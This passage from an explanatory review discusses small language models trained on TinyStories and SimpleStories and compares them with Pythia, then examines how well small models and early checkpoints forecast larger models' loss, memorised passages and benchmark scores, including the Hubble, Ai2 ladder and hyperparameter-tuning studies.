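In one reasoning prompt, a girl called Lily likes cats and dogs. Her mother has refused to get her a dog, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". A reader would naturally infer that Lily now wants a cat. In another prompt, a boy asks his mother what language people speak in France. The table shows how each model continued the prompts.

| Model | Lily | France |
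|---|---|---|
| 1M, 8 layers | "her mom." | "That sounds like fun, Tom." |
| 2.5M, 8 layers | "her mom if she could have a dog." | "Let's go to France!" |
| 8.3M, 8 layers | "her dad for a dog." | "It's called French." |
| 28M, 8 layers | "her dad for a cat." | "They speak English." |
| 33M, 4 layers | "her dad for a cat." | "They speak French" |
| 21M, 1 layer | "her mom again." | "It's called Spanish" |
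| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | "her dad. They brought her a Chihuahua" | "In France they speak French" |

All the story models write a grammatical sentence, and the eight-layer model makes the inference once it has 28M parameters, though a real child might also ask her father for a dog. On the France prompt, the 8.3M model answers correctly and the 28M model doesn't, which shows that a single completion proves little. GPT-2 XL, trained on web text that covers far more than a preschool child's world, also answers correctly.

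### Size relative to the difficulty of the text

On stories like these, a 2.5M-parameter model gets better grades than a GPT-2 model with 300 times as many parameters, so coherence can't depend on an absolute number of parameters. Eldan and Li argue that it depends on how large a network is relative to the text it has to learn.

The comparison with GPT-2 is an imperfect test of this idea, though. Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind pointed out to Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 had learned from very different data, and that a toddler trained only on toddler tasks might beat an adult at them. Chandra Bhagavatula of Ai2 wanted to see how GPT-4's grades compared with those of human readers, since GPT-4 might favour models it had helped to train. He didn't think this would affect comparisons between models all trained on similar stories.

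Other researchers have simplified ordinary web text instead of inventing stories. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, trained 36 models of 1M to 165M parameters on such text. On tasks in equally simple language, these models did about as well as models six times their size trained on unrestricted text.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more controlled experiment. They took 2B tokens of educational web pages and had a language model rewrite them paragraph by paragraph in shorter sentences and simpler words. When a rewrite went wrong, they dropped the paragraph from both versions, so the two corpora cover the same content. They then trained models of six sizes on each version, from 28M to 500M parameters, not counting embeddings.

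As the models got smaller, perplexity rose much faster on the original text than on the simplified text, with a particularly sharp rise at 28M. The argument about relative size predicts this. But Velasco and Roque measured the rise as a difference in perplexity, and simpler text usually has lower perplexity at every model size. If perplexity went from 20 to 30 on one corpus and from 10 to 15 on the other, both would have risen by 50%, but the difference would be twice as large on the first. This may account for some of the gap between the two corpora.

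Simplifying the text also did little to improve the models' abilities. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the 28M models averaged 67.4 when trained on the original text and 67.1 when trained on the simplified text, and the 500M models averaged 71.2 and 70.8. On BLiMP, the grammar test, models trained on the two versions scored about the same at every size. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained on the original text usually scored higher, by 3.3 points at 256M and 7.0 at 500M.

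Eldan and Li's stories use simpler wording than web text and cover far fewer subjects. Velasco and Roque simplified the wording but kept the subjects, and their small models became no better at grammar. This suggests that the stories help small models learn grammar largely because their subject matter is narrow, although nobody has varied wording and subject matter separately in a single experiment.

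### Faults in the stories and their successors

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that about 15% of the TinyStories training stories are duplicates and that about 30% of the validation stories also appear in the training set. Losses measured on that validation set are therefore probably too low. The GPT-4 grades are less affected, because Eldan and Li wrote the story openings themselves.

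The stories are also formulaic. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of them. Their data set, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Each prompt specifies a topic, a theme, a style, a narrative feature, and the part of speech and first letter of the opening word. In the English stories, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of them.

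These repetitions matter when studying the inside of a tiny model. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each data set and looked for the pairs of tokens that its parameters link most strongly. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of the text to "once". Stray symbols left in the stories accounted for 6% to 10% of the strong links. Eldan and Li had found that the neurons of a 1M model are easier to interpret than those of GPT-2 XL. One neuron in the small model responded to pronouns used as the subject of a sentence, and another to the first mention of the main character. But Eldan and Li examined only a few neurons, and some of the regularity in such a small network may come from how regular its stories are.

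Story data also make it possible to train a proper suite with little compute. *Spectral Reach* (2026) used SimpleStories to train eight sizes from 1.2M to 134M parameters, each from three random starting points and with the text in the same order. However, the learning rate differs about 67-fold between the smallest and largest models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) trained five sizes from 344K to 28.8M parameters on six amounts of TinyStories text. Other groups have written similar stories in other languages, including 17 languages of India and its neighbours in *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026).

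### The gap between TinyStories and Pythia

The TinyStories models differ from the Pythia models in training text and tokenizer as well as size, so the two sets don't form a single series. The TinyStories models use a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, while Pythia uses one of about 50,000. If a mechanism appears in one set and not the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

The tokenizer alone can have a large effect. Finke and colleagues trained the same network on SimpleStories with GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary and with their own 4,096-token vocabulary. The smaller vocabulary raised the coherence grade by 26.7 points out of 100, even though it cut the total parameter count from 65M to 35M.

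According to Finke and colleagues, the names of the TinyStories models leave out the embedding parameters. The 33M model has 68M parameters in total, nearly as many as Pythia 70M. Outside the embeddings, it is considerably larger than Pythia 70M, which has 18.9M such parameters, so a chart ordered by model name would put the two in the wrong order.

Researchers generally use tiny models to form hypotheses, which they then test in larger ones. This is a reasonable reply, because the objection applies mainly when an effect fails to carry over. If an effect from a story model is missing in Pythia, nobody can tell whether the text, the tokenizer or the size is responsible. When the effect does appear, it has held despite changes in all three, which is stronger evidence than if only one had changed. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that mice may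 be good models of human vision but poor models of human depression, so one has to check each case.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They derived what the parameters of a transformer with only attention layers should look like early in training. In their theory, the parameters reflect three statistics of the training text: which words directly follow each other, which words tend to come after the same words, and which words appear earlier in the same passage. In TinyStories, for example, the third links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

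To test the theory, they trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They compared its parameters with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, still much too high for fluent writing, so the test covers only the beginning of learning.

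Im and colleagues then studied Pythia 1.4B and ordinary web text. Because Pythia also has MLP blocks, its parameters can't be compared directly with the predictions. They measured which tokens each layer treats as similar and compared this with what the word statistics predict. The match was close in every layer at the start of training, then weakened, beginning with the early layers. They tested only one size of Pythia, but the result fits the finding of Michaelov and colleagues that models from 14M to 12B parameters all begin with simple word statistics.

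Simple training text limits the hypotheses that researchers can draw from a story model. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) argues that this text should produce simple circuits, such as the one for indirect objects, but not highly intricate ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that the neurons of a five-layer model trained on TinyStories specialise in syntax, the states of characters and storytelling conventions, and it describes abstract reasoning and world knowledge as out of reach at that scale. If a story model lacks a mechanism of that kind, that is almost no evidence about whether larger models have it.

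### An abrupt change in a 3.6M model

Some claims from tiny models have not yet been checked this way. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6M-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds and a text of only 1.1M characters. At intervals they had the model write 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

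The loss fell smoothly over 600 epochs (passes through the text), but between epochs 230 and 250 the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different wrong words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply, and "you" replaced the fragments "y" and "yo". Hong and Hong argue that the model reorganised itself abruptly. They stress that the change shows on a linear time axis, whereas Wei and colleagues plotted emergent abilities against a logarithmic scale of computation.

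As part of their evidence, Hong and Hong counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for events that occur at random and independently at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution). It fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for wrong words. They interpret this as a shift from random to regular use of words.

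But the ratio would change in this way even if the model never became more regular. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a stretch then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p. As p rises from 5% to 90%, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.90 for wrong ones. So most of the reported shift may just mean that the model got more words right.

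The sudden improvement could also come from how it was measured, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about larger models. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Hong and Hong had the model always pick the most likely next character, so a small change in its probabilities can switch the output from one word to another. The timing seems real, though, since it was similar in all five runs.

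Hong and Hong say they have not tested larger models or other texts. Pythia would not be a direct test, because its tokens are whole words or large parts of words, so it never has to learn to assemble "you" from single letters.

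## Predicting large models from smaller or earlier ones

When researchers look for a small model's effect in a large one, they usually know what the large model does before they decide whether the two match. Forecasting is a stricter test because researchers predict a number for the large model using only small models or early checkpoints, and then measure the error. Forecasts of loss are the most reliable. Forecasts of more specific behaviour, such as which passages a model will memorise or its score on one test, are less reliable.

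### The loss curve and the skills beneath it

Forecasts of loss use the scaling law, which in plain letters is

L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here e is the floor, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters (p) and too little text (d). To make a forecast, a researcher trains small models of several sizes on several amounts of text, finds the five constants that best fit their losses, and plugs in the large model's p and d.

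The exponents i and k are often small, so the penalties shrink slowly. With an exponent of 0.2, halving the size penalty takes 32 times the parameters. If both exponents are 0.2 and the developer splits computation optimally between size and text, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,000 times the computation.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why loss falls smoothly even though individual abilities often appear abruptly. Its quantization hypothesis is that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills, called quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. The model also assumes that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that the chance of a piece of text calling for the k-th skill on the list is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A few skills are therefore needed constantly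 and most only rarely.

A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever predicting the text requires a later one, and the combined frequency of all the later skills is proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to p, so the loss above the floor falls as 1/p^α, which is the scaling law. The loss curve is smooth because it sums many small jumps. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1), slightly smaller than the one for parameters.

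They built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check that this can happen. In each one, the model had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly, as predicted, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10M tokens of held-out text. Across the six smallest, the average loss fell by about 17% for every tenfold increase in parameters. The 6.9B model did not fit this curve, and they left it out of the fit, so a forecast of its loss from the six smaller models would have been wrong. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several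 sizes depend on several skills at once. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough overlapping skills could produce almost any gradual curve.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper's "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, gives the same exponent for parameters and training steps. This seems closer to published results, although the model also fails for some distributions of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the hypothesis to cases where text is scarce. The number of skills a model can learn depends on both its number of parameters and the amount of distinct text, and rereading the same text adds no new rare skills. Extra parameters should therefore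 help less when there is little text.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, researchers can use small models to predict how much the loss will fall, but not which skills will appear next. Chance also makes skills harder to predict, since runs of the same size can fall into two clusters, one with a skill and one without it.

### Which passages a large model memorises

Memorisation is a good subject for forecasts because each training passage is either memorised or not. In the original Pythia study, Biderman and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model then produced the next 32 tokens exactly. In the 12B model, the memorised passages were spread evenly over the training order, although the researchers had expected models to memorise more of the text they read late in training. The number of memorised passages in each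 group of 512 closely followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if they occurred at random at a constant rate.

*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* concluded that developers can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training. It suggested putting the text at the beginning anyway, so that developers could check early whether the model was memorising it and stop the run if necessary. This works only if an early checkpoint shows what the finished model will have memorised.

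Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, and also tested whether smaller finished models could predict what the 12B model memorises. Precision is the share of passages memorised by the predictor that the finished 12B model also memorises. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the 12B model that the predictor also memorises. The 70M model had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 19.7%. If the 12B model memorised 1,000 passages, the 70M model would flag about 206, be right about 197 of them, and miss 803 of the 1,000.

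The table orders the predictors by training compute, calculated as non-embedding parameters multiplied by training tokens and given as a share of the full 12B run.

| Predictor | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.2% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 410M model | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 11% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B checkpoint, 23M passages | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
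| Finished 2.8B model | 22% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B checkpoint, 44M passages | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 57% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B checkpoint, 85M passages | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B checkpoint, 126M passages | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Recall matters more than precision to a developer who wants to keep private data out of a model. A false alarm wastes a cheap test run, while a missed passage means paying for a large model that may leak it. All the cheap predictors have poor recall. Even the 6.9B model, at more than half the cost of the full run, misses a fifth of what the 12B model memorises.

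High precision and low recall together mean that the large model memorises nearly everything the small one does, and much more. The small model can therefore be used to identify passages that a larger one trained on the same text will almost certainly memorise, but it can't reliably rule passages out.

For about the same compute, a smaller model trained to the end predicts the large model better than an early checkpoint of the large model does. The 1.4B model takes less compute than the 12B checkpoint at 23M passages and predicts better. Biderman and colleagues found that when the test budget was more than about a tenth of the final run's compute, the best choice was the smallest model that could use up the budget. With very small budgets, larger models trained briefly did better. They also corrected an earlier draft, in which an error in the analysis code made the checkpoints' recall look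 much higher. Anyone who relies on that draft would be too optimistic about stopping runs early.

The test is also all or nothing, so a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as not having memorised the passage. A small model may have partly memorised passages that a large one can recite, and a graded measure might detect this. Another approach is to predict memorisation from the text itself. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a separate transformer to do this and found that predictions were easier for larger models and for passages that the models had not memorised.

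Predicting the parameters themselves is even harder. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* tried to predict how the parameters of Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M would change over the next 5,000 steps from recent checkpoints. The large weight matrices that do most of the computation were mostly unpredictable as a whole. Small groups of weights within them were predictable, but which weights belonged to these groups changed during training.

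### Passages planted on purpose

The passages Pythia memorised came from whatever happened to be in the Pile, so it's hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it appeared many times. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by planting the text themselves. They trained models of 1B and 8B parameters on 100B or 500B tokens, with and without added book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the team removed other documents that matched the planted texts.

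The 8B models memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1B models, which fits the Pythia results. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500B tokens memorised less than models trained on 100B. A forecast from a small run therefore has to account for the amount of other training text as well as model size.

This seems to contradict the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which the number of planted documents mattered and their share of the text hardly did, but the tasks differ. A poisoned model has to link one unusual trigger to one response, and almost nothing else in the corpus involves that trigger. To recite a biography, a model has to keep one person's many arbitrary details separate from other people's, and a larger corpus contains more details that it could confuse.

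Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models in which the added texts appeared in only one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end of the run. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training, whereas the Pythia study found that order made little difference.

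The most likely explanation is that Pythia's memorised passages often have near-copies elsewhere in the corpus, or are predictable enough to reproduce without memorisation. Removing near-duplicate documents would still leave shared fragments such as licence notices. A model can reproduce such passages regardless of when in training the counted copy appears. Hubble's planted texts had no near-copies to reinforce them after the quarter of training in which they were inserted. Hubble is the better guide for one person's private details, which rarely appear throughout a corpus, but its timing runs used only 1B models, and a larger model might forget less.

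Hubble also shows that measured memorisation depends on the test used. When the 8B model had read Wikipedia passages four times in 100B tokens, its loss on them was measurably lower than on passages it had never read, but it did not recite them noticeably more often until there were 16 copies. Reading test questions once was enough to raise the model's accuracy on them in three benchmarks, usually with no improvement on questions it hadn't read. Benchmark scores can therefore rise with model size partly because larger models remember more of the answers, which would distort forecasts based on those scores.

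### Forecasting task scores

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at Ai2 (2024) used small models to predict the test accuracy of OLMo 2 7B and 13B at the end of their main training stage. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with the same architecture and mixture of text as the targets. The ladder had four sizes, from 190M to 1.3B parameters outside the embeddings, each trained for four lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% as much computation as training the two targets.

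They made each forecast in two steps because accuracy does not follow a scaling law directly. First, they fitted the scaling law to the task loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints of the ladder models. For MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, the published curve is

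accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 (L − 0.62)))

When the loss L is high, accuracy is 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, and it rises towards 100% as the loss falls. For the 7B model, the fitted scaling law gives a floor of 0.45, a size penalty of 0.21 and a data penalty of 0.09. These add up to a task loss of 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51% on the curve. The actual accuracy was about 49%, and the paper's own forecast, which used unrounded constants, was within 0.6 points. Rounding the constants to two decimal places adds a couple of points of error because the forecast extends far beyond the data.

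The table gives the errors for all eight tasks.

| Task | Error at 7B (points) | Error at 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Some of these forecasts are very good for 1% of the compute, but an error of 10 points on ARC-Challenge is large enough to make a forecast useless for many purposes. Tasks on which the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated across its last ten checkpoints also tended to have larger forecast errors, so this fluctuation is a partial warning sign.

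The same ladder's forecasts were less accurate for OLMo 2 32B, which has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest ladder model, but those for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points of the actual scores. For a fixed compute budget, adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer.

Some choices may make these results look better than an ordinary forecast would. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisier. They also tried several intermediate measures on the same targets. Ordinary loss on web text gave a lower average error than task loss, about 2 points versus 4 at 7B. However, it did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. A forecaster who had to choose one method before seeing the target's scores wouldn't know which to pick.

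The ladder also fails completely when small models score at chance. In the main experiment, the researchers compared the loss on each possible answer and took the lowest as the model's choice. In the more usual format, the prompt lists the options and the model must reply with a letter, which small models can't do at all. OLMo 2 7B suddenly learned to do this at about step 70,000, after some 290B tokens, and the 13B model at about step 20,000, after some 170B. To forecast MMLU in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's own training and the first quarter of the 13B model's. The errors were under half a point, but these forecasts required much more compute than forecasts from small models.

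Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They reanalyzed the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks to check whether accuracy improved steadily as loss fell. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to fit.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bhagia and colleagues chose eight well-behaved tasks, while the 46 that Lourie and colleagues studied include many poorly suited to forecasting. Lourie and colleagues also looked for a simple curve that becomes a straight line after a transformation, but an S-shaped curve could fit some of the sudden jumps. The 39% figure comes from a single collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts.

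More worryingly, the same task can show a different trend when the setup changes. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group of models and improved steadily in another, and the two experiments differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in one group because the models in that group covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecast that works for one suite therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

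### How well tuned the small models are

All these forecasts assume that each small model performs as well as its size allows. *Small-Scale Experiments* tests this assumption by varying the number of random hyperparameter settings tried at each size. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to models of 4M to 34M parameters, checked it on models of 67M to 134M, and kept a 268M model for the final test. With 4 settings per size, the small models showed no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

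Settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss are rarer in small models. They make up 7.9% of random draws at 4M parameters and 28.1% at 134M. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such setting at 4M parameters and a 73% chance at 134M. Reaching 73% at 4M parameters takes 16 tries.

This matters for suites because their developers usually try few settings at each size. Pythia's developers, for instance, prioritized consistency. If the smallest models are further from their best loss than the largest, part of the apparent benefit of size comes from better tuning. A curve fitted to those models will be too steep and overestimate how well larger ones perform. The random draws probably exaggerate the problem, since developers start from settings that have worked before.

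Long extrapolation is unsafe even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data but gave very different floors, which make up most of the forecast far from the data.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Let x be the number of parameters divided by 4 million, and consider two possible laws for the loss.

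| Parameters | 1 + 2/x^0.2 | 0.5 + 2.5/x^0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 34M | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 134M | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 100B | 1.26 | 1.05 |

No realistic experiment on models of up to 134M parameters would tell these two laws apart, yet at 100B they disagree by 0.2.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this when they compared transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each block (pre-norm) with transformers that do so after each block (post-norm). Pre-norm was better at the sizes they trained. When they let each arrangement have its own floor, the fits predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at larger sizes. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They prefer pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the fits are most reliable. That is sensible, but it is a judgement based on small models, and they did not measure the large ones.

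Even so, small models can be a good use of limited compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, one 1B run takes about as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 65,536 runs at 4M.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, and they do not try to predict the abilities directly. If the assumption holds, a researcher can compare two designs by loss alone, without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring.

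The main support comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 checkpoints by plotting each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models with different sizes, learning rates and even architectures fell on nearly the same curve, but changing the training text moved the curve substantially. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar single curve for models of several sizes trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and its curve holds for accuracy too.

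Changing the training text breaks the link because loss is an average over many kinds of text. A model trained mainly on web pages and one trained partly on code could have the same average loss on a mixed sample, even though one is better at conversation and the other at programming. The choice of sample can even reverse a comparison. In the results that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, models trained on two different web corpora swapped places on a question-answering test when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on the Pile and on its deduplicated version fell on slightly different curves, so researchers shouldn't mix the two versions in one forecast.

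Even for models trained on the same text, training loss only approximately predicts performance on test tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two models trained on the same 250B tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on test tasks.

Later training widens such gaps. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during pretraining. Some models with similar pretraining loss reached different accuracy on reasoning problems after the same fine-tuning, and in some cases the model with the lower loss ended up worse. In the EvoLM experiments, mid-run checkpoints similarly fell behind complete shorter runs once both were fine-tuned. Two models with equal pretraining loss are therefore more likely to perform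 alike before fine-tuning than after developers turn them into assistants.

### The distance to the strongest systems

The largest target in these forecasts has 32B parameters. Pythia stops at 12B, and Hubble at 8B. Companies' strongest systems are larger, but their sizes are not disclosed, so an outsider can't put the right p and d into a scaling law. If one of them had a trillion parameters, it would be about 30 times the size of OLMo 2 32B and nearly 800 times the size of the largest ladder model. Ai2's forecasts were already less accurate for a target 25 times the size of that ladder model.

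Every successful forecast here used small models trained on the same text as the target model, and outsiders don't have the text that companies use. This missing information matters at least as much as the distance. Companies can build their own ladders of small models. Bhagia and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 used small models to forecast its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which took at least 5% as much compute as the final training run.

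The strongest systems also go through extensive post-training, and people care about abilities such as completing long programming tasks, on which a 1B model would score zero. Researchers can sometimes get around a score of zero by measuring how much probability a small model gives to a correct answer, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* does for school mathematics and short programs. This requires a known correct answer, and a task that takes an agent hours and can be finished in many acceptable ways has no single text whose probability a researcher could track from 190M parameters upwards.
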